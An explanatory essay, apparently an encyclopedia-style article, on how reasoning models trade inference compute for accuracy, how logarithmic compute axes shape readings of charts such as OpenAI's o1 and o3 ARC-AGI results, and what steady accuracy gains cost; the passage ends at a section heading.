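# Logarithmic compute axes and the cost of steady gains in reasoning models

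## Reasoning models, inference compute and logarithmic axes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. These models became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, and have since become the norm among leading systems. The longer the chain a model writes, the more computation it spends on a question. Developers often show the effect of extra computation by plotting the model's accuracy on a test against the amount of computation used. The horizontal axis is often logarithmic, which means that each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor, and the points often fall close to a straight line. People disagree about how much progress that line represents.

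*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of a chain of thought with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then forces each line to fit. A reasoning model writes much more text before it answers. It goes through the lines, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and settles on the coffee bean.

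Producing that text takes compute, and its length is usually measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A model produces one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network's active weights (the numbers set by training). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. At one multiplication and one addition per active weight, a token takes about 74 billion operations, plus some more for looking back over the earlier text. An answer of 200 tokens then takes about 15 trillion operations, and a chain of 9,000 tokens takes about 670 trillion. The fixed amount of work per token may also explain why a chain helps: if a problem needs more steps than one pass can hold, the model has to spread them over many tokens, and it can use the intermediate results in the text when it produces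 later tokens.

### How training produces long chains

Before reasoning models, users could get a chain of thought by adding a line like "Let's think step by step" to the question, and developers could train a model on human-written worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, does not require those solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the method, describing how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3.

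For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running computer code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward. So does an answer that keeps its reasoning and its conclusion inside the prescribed markers. Nothing in the reward concerns what the reasoning contains or how long it is. The algorithm then scores each answer against its own group:

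score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, ignoring the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no basis for preferring one answer to another. Questions are therefore useful when the model gets them right sometimes but not always.

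DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer and began to include checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. At step 8,200 the team raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

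One small experiment suggests that making responses longer does not in itself make them more accurate. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding longer responses directly in a model with only 2 billion weights that answers questions about images. The responses grew longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. This result may not carry over to large models, but it fits the design of DeepSeek's reward, under which long chains of reasoning became more common only because they more often ended in correct answers.

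Allowing longer responses seems to improve performance. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, describes one project that raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000, and performance improved at each stage. In two other projects, typical responses settled well below the limit, at around 5,000 tokens out of 16,000 and around 9,000 out of 24,000. The finished R1 model also uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still reasons too much on some easy questions.

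### Training compute and inference compute

In AI, "compute" means computation as a resource. Developers use training compute to make a model, from the initial training on trillions of tokens of text to the reinforcement learning that follows, and they pay for it once. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a task, and someone pays for it each time the model is used.

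Training is a one-time cost, so its share per answer shrinks as a model is used more, while every answer adds its own inference cost. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at about $500 million. If the model then writes a hundred billion answers, training comes to half a cent per answer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, inference costs half a cent for a 500-token answer and nine cents for a 9,000-token chain of reasoning, regardless of how many answers the model has already written.

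For most of the past decade, better models came mainly from larger training runs. In the research group Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares training a model with more compute to giving an employee more years of education, and the newer strategy of using more compute at inference to giving the employee more time for each task. A developer can do both, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, charts accuracy rising with each kind of compute on a logarithmic axis. Reinforcement learning adds to both costs, because the developer pays for the training once and the resulting model produces long chains of reasoning that make every use more expensive.

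### What the vertical axis measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, and benchmark accuracy is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. OpenAI reported that on the AIME, which has 15 problems, its older model GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 (12%) and o1 solved an average of 11.1 (74%). The scores are averages because a model may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

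Accuracy also depends on how much computation the tester allows. When OpenAI had o1 answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 answers to each problem and a second program to rank them, it reached 93%. A benchmark score is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used to get it. Scores also don't directly measure usefulness. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmarks often overstate what a system can do in practice, partly because some models' training data included the test questions.

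Another common measure, the time horizon, has no upper limit. The research non-profit METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them.

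### One data set on four charts

A logarithmic axis places each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100, and the point halfway between 1 and 10 is about 3.2. Zero cannot appear on the axis, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it, so the chart's author must choose a positive value for the left-hand edge.

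Take an invented model that answers the same benchmark with four different amounts of inference compute:

| Tokens per question | Accuracy | Logarithm of tokens | Logarithm of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 3 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 4 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 5 | 1.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 6 | 1.90 |

On a chart ten centimetres wide with two linear axes, the million-token point is at the right edge and the 100,000-token point is one centimetre from the left edge. The other two points are within a millimetre of the left edge. The curve rises steeply and then slowly, with the climb from 60% to 80% taking up nine tenths of the width.

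Making only the vertical axis logarithmic does not change that crowding, and it compresses the upper scores. The step from 60% to 80% is now less than half as tall as the step from 20% to 40%, so the curve looks even flatter towards the right.

If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the four points are evenly spaced horizontally and each is 20 percentage points above the last, so they form a straight line. Its slope is 20 percentage points of accuracy per tenfold increase in compute. Textbooks call this a linear-log chart, a name easily confused with "log-linear", and Ord's Forethought essay proposes "log-x chart" instead. If both axes are logarithmic, the points keep their even horizontal spacing, but each rise is smaller than the one before, so the line flattens as compute increases.

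The charts all show the same model. Whether the points form a straight line depends on both the data and the axes, so a straight line means something different on each chart. To show the difference, the last column below extends a straight line through the 1,000-token and 10,000-token points on each chart and gives its value at 100,000 tokens. This calculation ignores the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

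| Axes | A straight line means | Equation | Effect of an equal step to the right | Height at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | Linear growth | y = a + bx | Adding to x adds to y | 240 |
| Logarithmic y | Exponential growth | y = a · 10^(bx) | Adding to x multiplies y | 40,960 |
| Logarithmic x | Logarithmic growth | y = a + b · log x | Multiplying x adds to y | 60 |
| Both logarithmic | Power law | y = a · x^b | Multiplying x multiplies y | 80 |

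Extending a straight line through the same two points gives predictions ranging from 60 on the log-x chart to more than 40,000, depending on the axes. Those numbers are invented, but real data can also form a straight line on a log-x chart. Ord plotted the accuracy of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's reasoning model, on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote, and found a clear linear trend on a logarithmic token axis. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the number of tokens by roughly the same factor.

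Most people who have seen a logarithmic axis have seen a vertical one, in charts of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it the chip's computing power, doubles about every two years. Over fifty years, that makes 25 doublings, a factor of more than 33 million. On a logarithmic vertical axis, this growth appears as a straight line that rises no faster in the 2010s than in the 1970s. On a linear axis ten centimetres tall and ending in 2020, the curve would be a tenth of a millimetre high in 2000 and would gain its last five centimetres after 2018. The straight line makes the growth look smaller than it is, and readers who know this learn to think of such lines as more impressive than they look.

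That habit is a poor guide to a log-x chart, where equal steps along the horizontal axis multiply the input. Moore's law is plotted against years, which pass at the same rate whatever anyone does, whereas a chart of inference compute has an input that a user must buy and doesn't show time at all. The vertical scale is also hard to interpret, because accuracy stops at 100% and a rise from 60% to 80% may be worth far more to a user than a rise from 20% to 40%.

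## What equal gains cost when accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute

A straight line on a log-x chart has the equation

A = a + b · log10(C)

Here A is accuracy in percent and C is the inference compute per question, in whatever unit the chart's author has chosen. The logarithm log10(C) counts tenfold increases: it is 0 when C is 1, 1 when C is 10 and 2 when C is 100. The constant a is therefore the accuracy at one unit of compute, and b is the slope, the percentage points gained per tenfold increase. Solving for C gives the compute that a chosen accuracy requires:

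C = 10^((A − a)/b)

Accuracy is now in the exponent, so adding to A multiplies C.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord describes a climb from 20% to 80% accuracy with 100 times the inference compute as pretty common, especially on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning. Some models level off below 80% or climb at a different rate, often more slowly. If the compute at 20% counts as one unit, then a, the accuracy at one unit, is 20. The 60-point gain spans two tenfold increases in compute, so b, the gain per tenfold increase, is 30.

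| Accuracy | Compute (units) | Extra compute for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.36 |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 46.4 | 24.9 |
| 80% | 100 | 53.6 |

If accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, every ten-point gain multiplies the compute by 10^(10/30), or about 2.15. A single point takes about 8% more compute, and doubling the compute adds about 9 points. The factor stays the same as the total grows, so each ten-point gain adds more compute than the one before, and the last ten points account for 54% of the total.

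Small differences in the slope b greatly change the compute required, because a given gain multiplies compute by 10^(gain/b), and halving b squares that multiple. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same rise from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute, which is Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning compute.

On a linear axis 100 units wide, the curve passes 50% a tenth of the way across and 70% a little before the middle. Its slope at any point is b/(C · ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3, so one more unit adds roughly 13/C percentage points, or 1.3 points at 10 units and 0.13 at 100. Returns diminish from the first unit onward. The formula holds only over a limited range, because it gives 0% at about 0.2 units and 100% at 464, and a real curve has to bend before it reaches either.

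### Exponential in the score and exponential over time

People often say that AI costs grow or fall "exponentially" without saying which variable is in the exponent. In the formula above, that variable is the score. The formula doesn't include time, so a buyer with enough money for 100 units can have the 80% today. In Moore's law, by contrast, the variable is time in years.

Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025), a blog post by the chief executive of OpenAI, has one of each. Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and also that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The two claims are compatible. If C now stands for money, and prices fall tenfold a year, the cost of accuracy A after t years is

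C = 10^((A − 20)/30 − t)

If the cost of reaching any given accuracy falls tenfold each year, an accuracy of 80% that costs 100 units at the start will cost 10 after one year and 1 after two. Over the same two years, the cost of reaching 20% falls from 1 unit to 0.01, so 80% still costs 100 times as much as 20%.

Under these assumptions, a buyer who spends the same amount every year gains 30 points a year for as long as the line stays straight. If prices did not fall, the same gain would require ten times the spending each year, so cost would rise exponentially over time as well as with the score. The statement in Ord's Forethought essay that compute must rise exponentially to keep progress constant refers to this case.

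Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if it is not impressive as a function of resources. It cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year while better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, which together amount to a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute. If inference followed the same rates, the model in the worked example would gain about 32 points a year, 18 from more compute and 14 from better algorithms. A chart of scores against release dates would show the total gain but not how much came from each source.

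### Tokens, operations, dollars and seconds

The formula doesn't specify the unit of C, and the choice of unit can change the slope of the line. If one unit is always a fixed multiple of another, switching between them only shifts the line sideways. If the multiple grows with the length of the answer, switching also changes the slope.

Tokens are the easiest unit to count. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examination questions, argues for using them because they are tied directly to both computation and price. Models split text into tokens differently, but the counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9%, while differences in reasoning style led some models to write roughly five times as much as others. The gap in token counts for the same text can be larger, since Anthropic's newer models produce about 30% more tokens than its older ones, according to the company's *Pricing*.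 On the line in the worked example, 30% more tokens corresponds to 3.4 points of accuracy.

It also matters whether a chart counts the tokens a model may use or the tokens it does use, because the same answers would appear at different places on the axis. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Sonnet 3.7's mathematics scores rise logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens the model is allowed, and adds that it generally uses fewer than its budget permits.

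A token is not a fixed amount of computation either. The rule of one multiplication and one addition per active weight leaves out attention, the part of the network that looks back over the earlier text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses a simple formula for the floating-point operations (FLOP) behind one token when the context is L tokens long:

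FLOP = 2N + 4 · layers · heads · head size · L

N is the number of active weights, the heads are the units within each layer that use information from earlier tokens, and the head size is how many numbers each head handles per token. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of size 128. The fixed term is about 16 billion operations, and every earlier token adds about 524,000. The two terms are equal about 30,000 tokens into a text, where each new token takes twice as much computation as the first.

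Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, include attention in their compute estimates. They ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks and plotted accuracy against the estimated FLOP per question, on a logarithmic axis. They estimate that attention takes about 2% of the computation at 512 tokens, 12% at 4,000, 35% at 16,000 and more than half at 32,000. They conclude that the simpler rule, which leaves attention out, is inadequate beyond about 8,000 tokens, a length that chains of reasoning often exceed.

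The effect on a log-x chart is easy to work out. Suppose the Llama-sized model climbs from 20% to 80% as its answers grow from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, along a perfectly straight line:

| Tokens written | Accuracy | Trillion FLOP, including attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 186 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 4,220 |

When tokens grow 100-fold, FLOP grows about 260-fold. The first 30-point gain in accuracy requires an 11-fold increase in FLOP and the next requires a 23-fold increase, so the slope drops from 28 points per tenfold increase in FLOP to 22. The accuracy curve is therefore straight on a logarithmic token axis but flattens on a logarithmic FLOP axis, although the model and its answers are the same.

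A token axis also leaves out differences between models in compute per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Prucs and colleagues tested, has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Ignoring attention, it needs roughly a ninth as much compute per token as Gemma 3 27B, which uses all of its weights for every token.

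A dollar axis shows what users pay, but prices depend on business decisions as well as computation. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 80-fold difference is almost as large as the whole increase in the worked example. Most of Anthropic's current models have a flat rate, so a token in a 900,000-token request costs the same as one in a 9,000-token request, even though it requires more attention computation. Haiku 5.5 is an exception, at five times the price for longer prompts. Prices also change between versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output at $40, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, so the newer model would sit further left on a dollar axis even if it wrote the same amount. Tokens may also not be the only expense, and METR (2026), in a note on measures of model ability, recommends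 counting every cost of an attempt, such as the cost of running experiments.

Response time doesn't closely track any of these. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes how providers can produce each user's tokens faster only at a higher cost per token. Anthropic, for example, charges $80 for a million output tokens from Fable 5.2 in a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster, and $20 for customers who can wait for a batch.

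Running attempts in parallel further weakens the link between compute and waiting time. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can use the same compute for one long attempt or several shorter parallel ones. Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 the equivalent of 256 separate attempts at each question on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and reached 84.8% by using a scoring model to pick the best answer. If the attempts run at the same time, the user waits only slightly longer than the slowest one takes but pays for all 256.

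### What a percentage point is worth

The unit on the vertical axis is also a choice. Percentage points are sensible if every correct answer is worth the same and a wrong one does no harm. On a thousand such questions, going from 50% to 60% adds 100 correct answers, while going from 98% to 99% adds 10.

In that case the formula also shows how much to spend. A buyer should stop when another cent of compute brings in less than a cent. On the line in the worked example, this happens when spending per question reaches 13% of the value of a correct answer (b/ln 10, with b as 0.30). If a correct answer is worth $10 and a unit of compute costs 5 cents, the best choice is to spend $1.30, which buys 26 units and an accuracy of about 62%. Continuing to 80% would cost another $3.70 and bring in $1.75. If compute became cheaper, the best amount to spend would still be $1.30, and it would buy a higher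 score. METR describes the general version, in which the user puts a value on the score and each model then has its own best level of spending.

Many uses require fewer errors. METR notes that where reliability matters more and more, going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. Two common alternatives to accuracy are the error rate (the share of answers that are wrong) and the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one). METR also gives the "number of nines", −log10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. On this measure, 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3.

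| Measure | From 50% to 60% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 1 |
| Error rate | 50% to 40%, a fall of a fifth | 2% to 1%, a fall of half |
| Odds | 1 to 1.5 | 49 to 99 |
| Number of nines | 0.30 to 0.40 | 1.70 to 2.00 |
| Steps in a row with an even chance of no mistake | 1.4 times as many | 34 to 69 |

The last row uses an argument from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a task consists of n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. The longest task it has an even chance of completing is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. When p is close to 1, a gain that looks negligible on a benchmark can double that length.

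This is a good reason to distrust percentage points, but the formula doesn't always apply. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. A model that scores 98% on a benchmark may also always fail the same 2% of questions, and its chance of completing a long task would then depend on whether the task contained one of those problems.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show why no single scale will suit everyone. They imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often between checks. That engineer's measure stops at 100%, so extra compute eventually makes almost no difference. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and that measure has no upper limit. The number of nines in the accuracy rate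 also has no upper limit. They derive an approximation in which the nines keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even as accuracy flattens near 100%. Each halving of the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

Whether the growth in compute counts as exponential depends on the vertical scale. In the worked example, the odds of a correct answer rise from 0.25 at 20% accuracy to 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by four. A curve on which the odds grow as the 0.6 power of compute passes through all three points and stays within two percentage points of the straight line between them. On a real benchmark, the two could easily be indistinguishable, even though the compute needed grows exponentially with accuracy on the line and as about the 1.7 power of the odds on the curve. A power law can also demand very large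 increases in compute. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord takes the reciprocal of a language model's test loss, a measure of its inaccuracy on text held out from training, and finds that the training compute needed grows as the 20th power of that reciprocal, so doubling that reciprocal takes about a million times the compute. Whichever vertical scale is used, the model in the worked example still needs 100 times the compute to get from 20% to 80%.

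## What the o1 and o3 charts showed and left out

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's announcement of o1 included the chart that made the log-x form familiar. It showed roughly a climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute. The chart has two panels of scattered points, both with a vertical axis showing accuracy on the AIME when the model answers each problem once. The horizontal axis is training compute in the left panel and inference compute in the right. Both horizontal axes are labeled "log scale" and have no numbers.

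In the caption, OpenAI claims that o1's performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". The plotted points support this, but the caption gives no rate of improvement, so readers have to work it out from the axis. They can do so even though the axis has no numbers, because tick marks on a logarithmic axis repeat the same pattern with every tenfold increase. Ord reads each panel as covering almost exactly two tenfold increases, hence the 100-fold figure. The figures are read by eye, and the 80% is slightly above the 74% that OpenAI lists for o1 at its highest inference setting.

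The slope is therefore the same as in the worked example, but the chart doesn't show what any point cost. The leftmost and rightmost points could stand for a tenth of a cent and ten cents per problem, or for $1 and $100, and the chart would look the same. A buyer could not work out the price of another ten percentage points of accuracy, and a rival company could not place its own model on the axis.

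Customers also could not choose how much inference compute the model used. OpenAI had set it at one point on the curve without disclosing which, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) pointed out the next day. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, had just tested o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI sold while it finished o1. On the public puzzles, o1-preview did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize predicted that many more charts of accuracy against inference compute would follow.

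The training panel rises half as steeply, from about 33% to 66%, and is the starting point for Ord's 10,000-fold estimate for reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI is wary of that estimate because the slopes come from a few points on axes without numbers, and such trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see (*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 2026).

### The o3 chart of December 2024

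On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented results for a new model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done badly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

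The chart plots scores against the cost per puzzle in dollars, on a logarithmic axis. The released versions of o1 score between 25% and 32%, while o3 scores 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gave the numbers behind such a chart, with slightly different scores for o1:

| Model and setting | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
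|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3, low | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3, high | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

At higher compute settings, o1 wrote more tokens for each puzzle. For o3, ARC Prize followed OpenAI's instructions and instead raised the number of attempts, from 6 at the low setting to 1,024 at the high one. o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the high setting did not make it reason for longer per attempt. The high setting added about 12 points for roughly 170 times the tokens, or 5 points per tenfold increase. Ord (2025) calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at the high setting, nearly as many as in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

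The chart also labels the o3 results "tuned". OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and o1 had no such preparation. The 100 test puzzles were not public, so OpenAI had not trained o3 on the answers, but practice on similar puzzles presumably helped. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this practice, so the chart doesn't show how much of the gain over o1 came from the practice and how much from a better model.

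### Two cost ranges that did not overlap

The most expensive o1 result cost $1.31 per puzzle and the cheapest o3 result cost $20. The chart doesn't show whether o3 was the better model at a given cost, because it has no o1 score at $20 and no o3 score at about $1. Extending o1's trend across the 15-fold gap gives very different answers depending on the assumptions.

On the January figures, o1 gained 14.5 points while its cost tripled, a slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase in cost. A straight line with that slope reaches about 70% at $20, only 5 points below o3. The December chart shows scores rising from 25% to 32%, which at the same costs gives a slope of about 14. That line reaches 49% at $20, which would put o3 ahead by 27 points. o1 may also have been levelling off already, since going from low to medium added 10.5 points and going from medium to high added only 4. If o1 had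 stayed at 35%, o3's lead would be about 40 points. With only 100 test puzzles, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the slope a lot, so the data don't rule out any of these three possibilities.

ARC Prize called o3 a genuine breakthrough and argued that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more compute. That may be right, although the programmer Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by generating 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle and checking them against the examples. But the other models on the chart were versions of o1, which could already use additional compute to reason. In Forethought's essay on log-x charts, Ord thought that o3 probably improved on o1 at equal cost but called the public data weak evidence. Ord supposed that OpenAI had run the models at overlapping levels of compute and could see the answer on an internal version of the chart.

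### What o3 cost

The dollar figures on the o3 axis were estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize withheld the cost of the high setting and said only that it used about 172 times the compute of the low one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost figure for the low setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run.

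ARC Prize raised its o3 cost estimates tenfold in March 2025. Its first estimates work out at $60 per million tokens, the same rate as its o1 results. The new ones used the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, as a stand-in until OpenAI published a price for o3. Ord noticed in April that the low setting had gone from $20 to $200 per puzzle. The high setting, which the revised chart left out, had presumably gone from $3,000 to $30,000. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper introducing the next benchmark in the series, gives $200 and $20,000 for the two settings.

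In December 2025, ARC Prize revised the estimate again, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. This lowered the estimate to about $27 for the low setting and $4,560 for the high setting.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | o3, low | o3, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $20,000 to $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

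The upper figure for March 2025 is the token count multiplied by the new price. The token count is the same in every row, so the o3 points moved right by a factor of ten and then most of the way back without any change in what the model had done.

Ord concluded from the March version that o3 was barely above the o1 trend, and that its training on the benchmark could easily explain the difference. That conclusion depended on the o1-pro price. At $27, the low-setting point is close to its original position, where o3's lead over o1 could be small or large. The comparison with a person depends less on which estimate is used. Ord estimates that an untrained person would solve a puzzle for $3, while ARC Prize reports paying people roughly $5. Even the lowest estimate for o3, $20, is four times the $5 figure, and the latest estimate for the high setting is about 900 times that figure.

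OpenAI never sold the model on the chart, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released for sale in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products, gave it less inference compute and had not trained it directly on the benchmark. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At high, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not count that result because the puzzles the model answered sooner tended to be easier.

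In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported a complete result for the high setting. The released o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle. This cost is within o1's range, which made possible the comparison missing from the December chart. o1 had scored 20.5% at $0.43 and 31% at $0.79, so o3 scored about twice as high as o1's 31% result for less money.

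Part of that advantage probably came from a price cut. Willison reports that OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% on the day it introduced o3-pro, which was priced at ten times the new price of o3. ARC Prize's figure seems to reflect the cut, since the same table lists o3-pro at about eight times the cost of o3. Before the cut, the same answers would have cost about $2.50 per puzzle, more than o1's most expensive result.

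### Charts from other laboratories and later models

Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a chart of accuracy on the same 2024 AIME against thinking tokens. Customers can count these tokens and pay for them, whereas OpenAI labeled its axis only "compute". Ord finds almost exactly the same scaling in Anthropic's results as in the o1 chart.

Another chart in Anthropic's announcement avoids the main problem with the o3 chart. It plots the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, over the same range of steps, so readers can compare the two models at any point on the axis. They start at about the same score, and the newer one pulls ahead as the number of steps grows, which shows that it makes better use of additional steps.

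OpenAI kept using a logarithmic x-axis. During its livestream announcing o3, it showed a chart of AIME accuracy against what was probably training compute, and Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen. OpenAI's later charts showed successive models at several levels of token use, which allowed direct comparisons. Ord estimates from these charts that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark.

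After testing o3, ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results, and by June 2025 it was describing scores published without cost as "marketing, not science". Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task in dollars, with a line connecting one model's results at different reasoning levels. The chart leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

Launch announcements in autumn 2026 are less consistent. Their text does not settle whether the companies still draw logarithmic axes, but many of the scores they publish are maximums with no compute figure beside them. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, give each model's best result at any effort setting. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. Some entries name a setting, such as "medium" or "xhigh", but these labels only rank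 the settings of one model. Readers cannot tell from them how much more compute one setting takes than another, or whether "medium" means the same thing at two companies.

Other results include a cost or a time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a newer version of OSWorld at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, largely on cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

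The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also uses two different costs, but it is stronger than the one between o1 and o3 because the newer model scored higher while costing less. If extra compute never lowers a model's score, GPT-6.2 Astra would do at least as well with GPT-6 Astra's larger budget, and GPT-6 Astra would do no better with the smaller one, so the newer model would be ahead at both costs. This argument does not work for the December 2024 chart, where o3 scored higher than o1 but also cost more.

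Lower prices account for some of the saving. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's basic rates are 20% below its predecessor's and that the rate for cached input, text the model has already processed, fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. "Less than a third of the cost" is a ratio, so it gives the minimum distance between the two models on a logarithmic axis but not the dollar cost of either. A buyer could not get dollar costs from the o1 chart either.

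## Whether the logarithmic axis overstates progress

In January 2025, a month after OpenAI presented o3, Ord argued in Forethought's essay on log-x charts that they make inference scaling look better than it is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The o1 results form a rising straight line, which looks like steady progress.
2. The logarithmic axis hides how fast the costs multiply.
3. Exponentially rising costs usually mean that a problem is intractable or that the method is brute force, which means trying the same basic approach over and over.
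4. People who overlook this are more impressed by the results than they should be.

The line certainly looks steady. Whether that should impress anyone is harder to settle.

### Whether the axis hides the cost

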